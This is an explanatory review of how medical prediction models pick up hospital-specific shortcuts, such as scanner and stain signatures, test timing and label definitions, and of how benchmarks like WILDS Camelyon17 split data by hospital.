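When an image shows which hospital it came from, P(h | x) is close to 1 for that hospital, and the best prediction starts from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Ordinary training (ERM) therefore rewards a model for recognising hospitals whenever their rates differ. When the model sees an image from a new hospital, it still starts from the rate of whichever training hospital the image most resembles.

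In this study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Sorting a mixture of the two by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A model trained on both reached 0.931 on the mixture, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 among NIH's, so much of its performance on the mixture came from telling the hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the sets differed in how those cases were split between the two hospitals. They trained a model on each set and tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

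| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at its training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did at its training hospitals, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. In the most unequal sets, recognising the hospital alone gives an AUROC of about 0.76.

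The evidence that the shortcut did harm in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 of Indiana's X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the lowest score there (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the balanced model's (0.645 to 0.819). The experiment does firmly establish that a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals inflates a model's score on data from the hospitals it was trained on.

The same thing can happen inside one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The researchers later found that the two departments used portable scanners from different makers, and that one system stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for Mount Sinai alone could predict pneumonia more accurately by recognising the scanner.

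### Do pathology models still encode the hospital?

Pathology slides have a similar signature because laboratories slice, stain and scan tissue differently. Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled slides. It turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and other researchers train simple classifiers on these embeddings. If the embeddings contain information about which hospital a slide came from, any classifier trained on them can use that information.

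de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches of tissue from five cancer types and five centres. From the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the right centre for 99.3% of patches and the right cancer type for 83%.

The researchers also looked at why classifiers made mistakes. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common label among the most similar patches in its training data, so anyone can trace a mistake to the training patches that caused it. If the centre had no effect, a fifth of those training patches would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

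De Jong and colleagues compared models by taking each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and dividing the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, developed this idea into a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 20 models and 34 centres. Its robustness index has a different formula from the earlier one:

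$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0.5 means that biology and centre have equal influence. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and statistically correcting the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres, even when combined. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* (analytica-world) describes a case in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples.

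The index has a flaw of its own. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that it ignores any patch with no SO or OS neighbour close by. On Camelyon, a collection of tumour and normal tissue, it used only 10% to 46% of the patches, and a different selection for each model. They propose a margin that exists for every patch:

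$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Here $d_{SO}$ is the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, and $d_{OS}$ is the average distance to the five nearest OS patches. A positive margin means that the same kind of tissue from other centres is closer than a different kind of tissue from the same centre.

Across 20 models, the median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was positive for 13. Virchow2, which shared the highest median, still had a zero or negative margin for 12.9% of patches, compared with 99.3% for the worst model.

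All 20 models still encoded the centre. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified it from their features with an average accuracy across centres of 0.91 to 1.00. Accuracy was also 0.91 with features from DINOv2, a network trained on everyday photographs. The images themselves therefore contain clear signs of the centre, which general-purpose image features will tend to capture.

A model can encode the centre without making errors as a result. Grisi and colleagues trained tumour classifiers on sets of patches in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly associated. The classifiers became less accurate as the association grew stronger, but those built on models with a higher margin lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 at centres in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. This agrees with the X-ray experiment, where the hospital's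 signature did no visible harm as long as both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia.

Newer work has weakened the signature without removing it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses slides of the same tissues prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Fine-tuning makes the embeddings of the same spot more similar across these conditions and the embeddings of different spots less similar. Across seven foundation models, this raised the range of PathoROB index scores from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91 and barely changed how well the embeddings separated tissue classes.

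The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which biases that result upward. But the models also became better at matching tissue across stains and scanners that the extra training had left out. For stains, the share of correct matches rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. Several models became worse calibrated on other tasks. An index of 0.9 also still means that one in ten of the informative neighbours shares the centre but not the tissue class.

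### Test ordering and treatment

Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so the order carries information before the result arrives. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (*Biases in electronic health record data due to processes*, 2018) measured how much, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they built simple models to predict whether a patient would still be alive three years later. Some models used the test's result, while others used only the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test. All of the models included age, sex and race.

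For 174 tests, the test's result or its timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). When the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests.

For example, a white blood cell count that is too high or too low can be a sign of infection, leukaemia or a failing bone marrow, so we would expect patients with a normal count to do better.

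| White cell count | When staff took it | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Most patients who have blood taken at four in the morning, or twice in a day, have doctors who are worried about them. Many are inpatients, but that explained only part of the pattern. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test was ordered at all was associated with survival. An order usually went with worse survival, but for 22 tests, including the cholesterol tests typical of a routine check-up, it went with better survival.

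Agniel and colleagues showed that the timing of tests predicts survival, but they did not try a model at another hospital, so they did not show that the relation fails elsewhere. Each of their models also used only one kind of test, and a model with the whole record might find the same information elsewhere in it. The relation could fail in a hospital that draws blood from every inpatient at 4 a.m., because the hour would reveal little about who is in danger. The kidney-injury models of D'Amour and colleagues did worse after the researchers shifted the time stamps and removed some of the blood tests, which suggests that neural networks do pick up such patterns.

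Rockenschaub and colleagues describe how a sepsis model could come to depend on a hospital's testing protocol. The protocol may call for a fixed set of tests whenever staff suspect an infection. A model trained there can do well by recognising that set of tests, but will do worse where the protocol is different. It would also be of limited use in the hospital where it was trained, because staff would already suspect an infection by the time it raised an alarm.

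Whether this is a shortcut is debatable. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat the effects of hospital routine as noise, because a doctor's worry is real evidence about a patient and a model that uses it will be more accurate. That seems right for a hospital that trains a model on its own records and keeps its routines, but it is much less convincing for a model intended for use at other hospitals, because routines are among the things most likely to differ.

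Models can also come to depend on signs of treatment. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube in the chest, and in the NIH collection many of the X-rays that show the condition also show the tube. A model that relies on the tube, as the skin-cancer model relied on surgical ink, might pass a test at every new hospital, since doctors everywhere use chest tubes. But it would miss patients who have no tube yet, and they matter most in an emergency department.

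Drugs are harder to standardise than vital signs. Earlier researchers reported that adding drug data to a model made it less accurate, and Burger and colleagues note that few people have looked into why. They group individual drugs into broader kinds of treatment and, for the most important ones, record the dose rate. This makes the columns comparable between hospitals, but it doesn't remove differences in prescribing habits.

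### Codes, gaps and definitions

Hospitals also differ in how they record the same event. Staff enter diagnoses using codes from the International Classification of Diseases, some of which are more specific than others. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* gives the example of a woman pregnant with twins, for whom one hospital may enter a very specific code and another may not.

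Reimbursement rules also affect the data. They can influence a billing code more than the reason for the visit does, according to Agniel and colleagues, who cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. A model that uses these codes would treat the increase as a rise in depression itself.

Free text varies too. Many hospitals give staff templates for their notes, and a model trained on the notes can learn a template's stock phrases along with what the doctor added.

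Gaps in the record are informative, much as test orders are. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical health scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. Researchers who drop patients with too little data are therefore dropping healthier people, and how many they drop depends on how readily each hospital orders tests.

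Models can learn directly from which measurements are missing. For many variables, Londschien and colleagues also gave their models a marker for a missing value and the fraction of recent hours with a measurement.

Gaps in the data do the most damage when they affect the outcome the model is meant to predict. Londschien and colleagues usually label an hour as free of circulatory failure only if staff measured both lactate and blood pressure and both were normal. PICdb and the database from Zigong, another Chinese hospital, contain very few usable measurements of mean arterial pressure. Under the usual rule, almost every labelled hour in these databases would have been a case of failure, because high lactate plus drugs to raise blood pressure is enough to label an hour as failure without a pressure reading, while labelling it as free of failure requires one. For these two databases, the researchers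 therefore counted a missing pressure as normal if the patient was not receiving the drugs.

They made a similar change for kidney injury. A patient counts as a case if creatinine rises steeply, urine output is very low or dialysis starts, among other criteria. Staff recorded urine output only sparsely in PICdb, Zigong and NWICU, a database from 12 hospitals around Chicago. In these three datasets, a missing urine measurement counts as normal.

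The changes were reasonable, since there would otherwise have been hardly any negative cases. But a patient in Chicago whose kidneys are failing, and whose urine nobody measured, can now be labelled healthy. If a model correctly warns about this patient, the warning counts as a false alarm. Londschien and colleagues had also picked out these three databases as the least like the others, so some of the difficulty models have with them may come from the labels.

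The same definition can select different patients at different hospitals. An hour gets a label for circulatory failure only if staff measured lactate around that time. Londschien and colleagues publish summary statistics from which we can calculate the share of patients who ever received a label, and compare it with the share of labelled hours in which failure followed within eight hours.

| Database | Place | Patients with any label | Labelled hours followed by failure |
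|---|---|---|---|
| NWICU | Chicago area | 14% | 15.1% |
| eICU | United States | 16% | 17.8% |
| MIMIC-III (2001–2008) | Boston | 29% | 13.4% |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam | 41% | 9.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston | 46% | 13.2% |
| Zigong (changed rule) | China | 72% | 4.6% |
| HiRID | Bern | 74% | 5.2% |
| PICdb (changed rule) | China | 82% | 1.2% |
| SICdb | Salzburg | 93% | 3.9% |

Circulatory failure appears more common in datasets where fewer patients have a label. The most likely explanation is that some hospitals measure lactate in nearly everyone, while others measure it mainly in patients who already look unwell. If so, much of the difference between 17.8% in eICU and 3.9% in Salzburg comes from who was tested, not from how often circulation fails. Correcting a model's predictions for a new hospital's apparent base rate would then adjust them to that hospital's testing policy. Real differences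 in illness may also contribute, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

The X-ray labels had a comparable weakness. At Mount Sinai, software labelled an image as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, which Zech and colleagues say was more liberal than the practice for the other two collections. They think this could explain part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%. Another part probably comes from case mix, since most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

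### Country and period

Hospitals in different countries differ in all of these ways. In the data that Rockenschaub and colleagues assembled, about 35% of ICU patients in the two European databases were women, compared with about 45% in the two American ones. The median stay was 24 hours in Europe and 42 to 48 hours in the United States. American ICUs therefore probably admit some patients whom European hospitals would treat on an ordinary ward, so a model trained in one system and applied in the other is used on some patients unlike those in its training data.

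Testing habits also differ between countries. Agniel and colleagues note that Western countries generally test for prostate-specific antigen, a marker of prostate cancer, more than Asian countries do, and that more than a dozen countries have campaigns against unnecessary tests. Patients who live far from a cancer centre get less screening and are more likely to have surgery than chemotherapy.

Insurance probably matters too, because it affects who comes to hospital, how early they come and what the hospital records. Londschien and colleagues list such details for six databases, but only the two from Boston record patients' insurance, so researchers can't use this collection to compare its effect between countries. Similarly, only the American databases record race. When a model fails abroad, researchers can rarely say which of the many differences was responsible.

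Hospitals also change over time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained models on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied them to later patients at the same Boston hospital. By 2017–2019 the AUROC for sepsis had dropped by 0.090, although the patients' average age had risen by only a year and the sepsis rate had fallen only from 12.7% to 10.6%. Among 100 typical patients, of whom 11 would develop sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case than its early results suggested. Predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator held up better. Training on all the data up to 2016 helped, but the AUROC was still as much as 0.071 lower than that of a model trained on the latest patients.

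### Which differences can a model withstand?

A model can in principle withstand a change in case mix if its inputs include whatever makes the new patients different and its training data included enough patients like them. A model trained on adults should then have little trouble at a hospital with more 80-year-olds, but it will have trouble at a children's hospital, however carefully it was trained, because its training data included no children.

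A model can also stay accurate on new equipment, because a scanner doesn't alter the disease. Its developers need either training data in which the equipment doesn't predict the outcome, as in the balanced X-ray experiment, or images of the same tissue from several machines. Neither requires outcomes from the new hospital. The model may still fail if the new equipment doesn't capture the detail it uses, for example because a scanner blurs it.

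Correcting for a change in the base rate requires only one number from the new hospital if label shift is the right description, but checking that it is requires more data. Hospitals A and B had the same distribution of records and differed only in deaths, so no statistical test on B's records alone could have revealed the problem, no matter how many there were. To find out whether P(y | x) has changed, a hospital has to follow some of its own patients and compare their outcomes with the model's predictions. If the model still ranks patients well, the hospital can recalibrate it by estimating an intercept and a slope, which takes far fewer patients than training a new model.

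Recalibration is not enough when testing and treatment habits differ between hospitals, because the error then varies from patient to patient and the model also ranks patients less accurately. Developers can leave out the inputs that depend most on local habits, or use a method such as anchor regression, which penalises errors that differ between training hospitals. Either choice loses some accuracy at the training hospitals. If developers do neither, they need outcome data from the new hospital to retrain at least part of the model.

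When hospitals define the outcome differently, the data need new labels. Retraining or recalibrating a model on more local data with the existing labels can make the problem worse. If those labels count a missing urine measurement as healthy, for example, the model will learn to give low risks to patients nobody is monitoring. Someone has to decide what the outcome should be and then check whether it occurred in at least a sample of patients.

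## How do published benchmarks divide data by hospital?

A benchmark fixes the data, the outcome, the score and the split, which sets which patients are used to train a model and which are used to test it. Two benchmarks can use the same records and still measure different things when one tests the model on new patients from the training hospitals and the other tests it on patients from a hospital left out of training.

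### Five ways to split five hospitals

Suppose researchers have the records of 10,000 patients from five hospitals. Hospitals 1 (4,000 patients) and 2 (3,000) are in the north of a country, and hospitals 3 (1,400) and 4 (100) are in the south. These four share a database. Hospital 5 (1,500) is abroad and has its own.

| Split | Training data | Test data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
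| Random patient split | 80% of patients at every hospital | The other 20% | New patients at familiar hospitals |
| Fixed held-out hospital | Hospitals 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Hospital 3 | One new hospital |
| Leave-one-hospital-out | Four hospitals, five times over | The remaining hospital each time | New hospitals, and how much they vary |
| Regional split | Hospitals 1 and 2 | Hospitals 3 and 4 | A new region of the same country |
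| Leave-one-database-out | Hospitals 1 to 4, then hospital 5 alone | Hospital 5, then hospitals 1 to 4 | A new country, new software and a new record format |

The random split is the least informative about performance at new hospitals. Seven in ten of its test patients come from hospitals 1 and 2, and a model can improve its score by identifying each patient's hospital and using that hospital's death rate. But it is the right split when the model will be used at the same hospitals that supplied the data. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) covers such a case, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging their data. It uses tumour images from five hospitals and divides the patients 64:16:20 into training, validation and test sets.

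With five hospitals, leave-one-hospital-out gives five scores instead of one, so researchers can see how much the scores vary. Each score comes from a different model, though, and the developer would eventually release a sixth, trained on all the data. Researchers also have to choose between a plain average, which describes a typical hospital, and an average weighted by number of patients, which describes a typical patient. If the scores for hospitals 1 to 5 are 0.85, 0.84, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.78, the plain average is 0.77 and the weighted average is 0.83.

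A regional split hides differences between the hospitals in the test region. Here hospital 3 supplies 1,400 of the 1,500 test patients, so the model could do terribly at hospital 4 without changing the result much. An AUROC for the whole region also compares patients from different hospitals. If one hospital has a much higher death rate, a model can raise its AUROC by recognising that hospital's patients. The pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues also exploited differences between hospitals in this way. Scoring each hospital separately avoids both problems.

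Leave-one-database-out changes the amount of training data as well as its source. A model trained only on hospital 5 learns from 1,500 patients instead of 8,500, so a low score may be due more to the smaller training set than to the border.

### Which data tune the model?

Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, the strength of any regularisation penalty and when to stop training. They train several candidate models and keep the one that does best on validation data. These data can come from held-back patients at the training hospitals or from a separate hospital used for neither training nor testing.

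Choosing a model by its performance on held-back patients from the training hospitals doesn't require another hospital, but it favours models relying on shortcuts that work in those hospitals. Using a separate hospital can expose such shortcuts, but that hospital is then unavailable for training or testing. Because it is only one hospital, a model that works there may not work at another.

The evidence is mixed on whether to tune models on data from a separate environment. In DomainBed, as described earlier, tuning on held-back training data gave better results than holding out each training environment in turn. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that tuning on a separate validation environment worked at least as well as tuning on held-back training data. They suggest this is because their datasets tend to have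 many more environments, which resemble one another more than photographs resemble cartoons. The number of environments can't explain the result for their hospital dataset, which has only five.

Zhang and colleagues tried both rules. The misleading column they added to the eICU records was mostly right in the training regions, right for half the patients in the validation region, and mostly wrong in the test region. With the strongest shortcut, ordinary training (ERM) had an AUROC of 0.305 when tuned on the training regions and 0.678 when tuned on the validation region. On unaltered chest X-rays, the separate validation set made no clear difference to pneumonia prediction (0.718 against 0.697, with standard deviations of about 0.05). A separate hospital therefore seems to help most when the shortcut the model has learned fails there. The researchers arranged for this in the eICU data, but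 it may not happen with real hospitals.

Choosing settings by their performance on the test hospital defeats the purpose of the test, and the same problem can arise without anyone tuning a setting. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* warns that the usual protocol may still leak information about the test data. Burger and colleagues compare models trained on many databases with models trained on one. For the single-database models, they report the combination of model and training database that did best on the test database. They acknowledge that nobody could make that choice in advance, and offer the figure as a reference point, not as a realistic way to use a model.

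### Small hospitals, repeated patients and rescaled values

If a tenth of hospital 4's 100 patients die, the model's AUROC there is estimated with only ten deaths. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the 95% interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.97. With 1,000 patients and the same death rate, it would run from 0.75 to 0.85.

Real data have the same problem. If Zhang and colleagues' 30,680 patients were spread evenly over eICU's 208 hospitals, each hospital would have about 150 patients and 17 deaths. Researchers can merge hospitals into regions, as this study did, or leave out any hospital below a minimum size. A minimum size makes the scores steadier but limits them to larger hospitals. Small hospitals are the least able to train their own model, so they may have the most use for one trained elsewhere.

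Many people have more than one ICU stay, so a random split by stay can put the same person in both the training and test sets. Keeping only each patient's first stay, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids this. Splitting by hospital removes most of the overlap, although a patient who moves from one hospital to another can still appear in both sets.

Preparing the data can also give the model information about the new hospital. Suppose creatinine has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30 in the training hospitals, and the new hospital's laboratory reads 10 units too high, which raises its mean to 100. A patient whose true value is 120 has a reading of 130. Rescaling with the training hospitals' mean gives (130 − 90)/30 = 1.33, while using the new hospital's own mean gives the correct value, (130 − 100)/30 = 1.0. But if the new hospital's mean is 100 because its patients have worse kidney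 function, rescaling with that mean removes a real difference between the hospitals.

Either way, calculating a hospital's mean requires records from that hospital, so this is domain adaptation without outcomes. A study of domain generalisation should take its means, and anything else it estimates, from the training hospitals. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*. They used the training images to work out how to compress each image's embedding from 768 numbers to 512, then applied the same compression to the rest.

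The same applies to filling in missing values. Using the average over all hospitals, including the test hospital, leaks a little information from the test hospital, whereas carrying a patient's last measurement forward leaks none because it uses only that patient's record.

### Camelyon17: one split in detail

The best-known hospital benchmark is the version of Camelyon17 in WILDS. It uses the 50 slides from five Dutch hospitals mentioned earlier, which show lymph nodes from patients with possible metastatic breast cancer. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tissue that pathologists outlined as tumour.

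Three hospitals supply 302,436 training patches. A fourth supplies 34,904 for tuning, and the fifth supplies 85,054 for testing. The training hospitals supply another 33,560 patches for measuring in-distribution accuracy.

Half the patches in every set show tumour, by design. This makes accuracy easy to interpret, since random guessing gives 50%, but it removes any difference between hospitals in how common tumour is. The benchmark is therefore of little use for testing how a change in tumour frequency affects a model, and its calibration results apply to an artificial mix of patches.

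Koh and colleagues trained each method ten times from different random starts. The table gives average percentage accuracy in their original experiments, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets. CORAL and IRM are described earlier, and Group DRO gives more weight to whichever training hospital currently has the highest loss.

| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital (tuning) | Fifth hospital (test) |
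|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

ERM has the lowest average at the fourth hospital and the highest at the fifth. The differences at the fourth are small and could be due to chance, but at the fifth CORAL scores nearly 11 points below ERM, a gap of more than three standard errors. Choosing a method by its score at the fourth hospital would not have revealed this gap.

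Single runs are even less reliable. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, two runs of ERM that differ only in their random start will often be 7 or more points apart. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten runs on this dataset, but only three on the others. Some of their models did well at all the hospitals, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify these models from the training and validation data. More runs would make the average at the fifth hospital more precise, but would not measure performance at a sixth.

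The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% probably reflects more than the change of hospital, because the in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The researchers placed a patch every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap and a test patch can share part of its image with a training patch. Accuracy would probably be lower on new patients at the same three hospitals. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) also trains on data from these hospitals, but it uses different patients for its training, validation and internal test sets.

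Separating slides causes a problem because some contain far more tumour than others. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a benchmark of eight foundation models, reports that keeping slides separate would make the share of tumour patches vary from 0.1% to 83%. Koyun split by patch instead, and treats the in-distribution scores as an upper bound.

Accuracy might also have fallen because the fifth hospital's slides are harder to read. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from the hospital's absence from the training data. The standard deviation also rose, to 9.8 points, so some runs benefited much more than others.

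*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports similar figures for a network trained in nearly the same way but tuned on the training hospitals. It scored 96.6% on those hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth. The fourth hospital's score is about 6 points lower than in the original experiments, where the researchers stopped training when that hospital's score was highest. One would expect this difference if tuning on a hospital inflates the score there, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

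### Camelyon17 scores today

Published scores for the fifth hospital are now far higher. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that collects results, lists 95.44% for the best method, which uses a self-supervised vision transformer (a network that first learns from images without labels). ContriMix follows at 94.6% and MBDG at 93.3%. ERM reaches 92.1% with "targeted augmentation", which alters the training images to imitate differences expected between hospitals. The next method scores 77.1%. Wizwand's *WILDS* page also lists 97.1% for classifying tiles (patches) but doesn't name the model.

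The methods above 90% were not all developed under the same rules. Koh and colleagues knew that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, and that varying the colours of the training images could close the gap on a similar dataset. They therefore planned two leaderboards. One bars colour-specific techniques and pretrained networks in order to compare general-purpose training methods, and the other allows both. Ordinary training with the right image changes scores about 22 points above the original baseline. That gain is useful to a pathology laboratory, but it depends on somebody knowing in advance what will differ.

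Methods also differ in whether they use the test hospital's own slides. The original Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides from the same five hospitals, and 950 of them have no tumour outlines. WILDS has since added unlabelled data to eight of its datasets without changing the labelled data or the metrics, so old and new scores come from the same test. But a method that learns from the fifth hospital's unlabelled slides is doing domain adaptation, so its score doesn't show how well it would do at a hospital that supplied no data.

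Researchers have also been testing on this one hospital since 2020. They see the scores and publish the methods that did well, so some of the progress may be specific to that hospital's slides. Koyun guards against this by training on one hospital and testing on another, for all 20 ordered pairs. For each foundation model, a logistic regression is trained to recognise tumour from the embeddings of 14,000 patches. The average AUROC at the new hospital ranged from 0.849 for CLIP, trained on captioned web images, to 0.995 for Virchow2, trained on pathology slides.

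An AUROC of 0.995 after training on a single hospital is strong evidence that this task is nearly solved for the five hospitals. The AUROC is not directly comparable with an accuracy of 95%, because a model can rank patches almost perfectly and still score most normal patches above the cut-off for tumour.

Even 20 pairs cover a narrow range of equipment. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five hospitals used the same type of scanner and the other two each used a different one, so only some pairs test performance on a new type of scanner.

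Accuracy is now so high that researchers have begun to study whether the predicted probabilities can be trusted. Zheng and colleagues used the official split and embeddings from the foundation model Phikon. They report that their method cut false negatives at the fifth hospital by up to 90% and calibration error by up to 88%. Each figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and they trained the comparison neural networks only once. They also chose most of their settings on PCam, an older collection of tumour patches from two hospitals. If the fifth hospital is one of those two, its data were used in the tuning.

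### How benchmarks choose what to hold out

Patient records have no single standard split like Camelyon17's. The table compares the main designs that have fixed rules, including three for images. Calibration error here is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of predictions. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

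| Benchmark | Environments | Held-out unit | Data for tuning | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues (Camelyon17) | Five hospitals | One fixed hospital | A separate hospital | Accuracy |
| Koyun (Camelyon17) | Five hospitals | Each hospital, after training on one other | Settings fixed in advance; training hospital for recalibration | AUROC, calibration error, Brier score |
| PhysioNet 2019 (sepsis) | Three hospital systems | One hidden system | Left to the teams, who saw only the other two | Usefulness of early warnings |
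| Zhang and colleagues (eICU) | Four US regions, plus hospitals with no recorded region | The South | Training regions, or the hospitals with no region | AUROC |
| Zhang and colleagues (chest X-rays) | Four collections | PadChest | Training collections, or Chest-Xray8 | AUROC |
| Burger and colleagues (ICU records) | Databases from the United States, Europe and China | Each database in turn | Training databases | AUROC, AUPRC |

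The PhysioNet challenge of 2019 has the strictest separation. Its organisers released hourly ICU records from two hospital systems and withheld those from a third, so no team could tune on the third system. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on hidden patients from all three systems. The score rewarded warnings in the hours around the onset of sepsis and penalised missed cases and false alarms. Researchers who now download the public records get data from only two systems, so they cannot repeat the test on the third.

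In the eICU experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on patients from the Midwest (10,985), the West (4,527) and the Northeast (2,495). They tuned on the 1,846 patients from hospitals with no recorded region and tested on the 10,827 from the South. One sentence in the paper lists the South as a training region in place of the Northeast, but the South is the test region in both the table of regions and the results.

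They chose the South because its patients' demographics looked the most distinct, but models did about as well there as an oracle. For X-rays, they trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested on PadChest, because it was the only collection from outside the United States and earlier work had found that models transferred to it worst. Choosing a test set where models have already done badly makes a loss of accuracy very likely, so the size of that loss shouldn't be taken as typical of a new hospital.

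WILDS has a similar bias by design. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which standard models lost a lot of accuracy, and left out several real shifts that caused little or no loss. They also chose Camelyon17's fifth hospital as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Both choices make sense for a benchmark meant for developing better methods, since a test that every method passes can't rank them, but they make WILDS a poor guide to how often models fail in new settings.

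BEDS-Bench, by Avati and colleagues, builds several out-of-distribution settings from two open databases of patient records and runs several prediction tasks in each. With only two databases, it has just one pair for testing how well a model transfers from one database to another.

Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB) is a software framework. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Jagd, DeVries and Winther, 2025) describes how it selects patients, harmonises several public databases and trains models on a range of tasks. Researchers decide which database to hold out, so two papers that use YAIB can test different things, and a reader has to check the split in each.

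A medical benchmark can test distribution shift without a change of hospital. TableShift, a collection of tasks on tabular data, includes ICU records, hospital readmissions and the public sepsis records from PhysioNet. It holds out patients by insurance, admission source or length of stay. Good performance on these tasks shows that a model works on a different group of patients, but not necessarily at a hospital absent from its training data.

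### Two databases from one hospital

Studies sometimes train a model on one of MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV and test it on the other, but both databases come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital switched its ICU software from Philips CareVue to iMDsoft MetaVision in 2008. Testing across the two databases therefore involves different software and different years, but the same location and much the same hospital role.

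This is a reasonable test of whether a model still works after a change of software or the passage of time. Such changes can make predictions much worse, as happened with sepsis predictions at the same hospital. A poor result is therefore informative, but a good result is weak evidence that the model would work at other hospitals, because local habits that last for years would help it in both databases.

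MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also overlap in time, so some patients may be in both. Londschien and colleagues avoided the overlap by using only the CareVue part of MIMIC-III, which has 34,154 stays between 2001 and 2008. This part includes newborns but MIMIC-IV does not, so a comparison meant to isolate the effect of time and software also needs an age limit.

Jagd and colleagues pretrained a model on eICU and MIMIC-IV and then adapted it to MIMIC-III, which they call an unseen dataset distinct from the training sources. However, MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV. Their experiment with eICU held out is a better test of new hospitals, because the model was then pretrained only on data from Boston. In both experiments they trained the model further on the held-out database, so the results measure domain adaptation.

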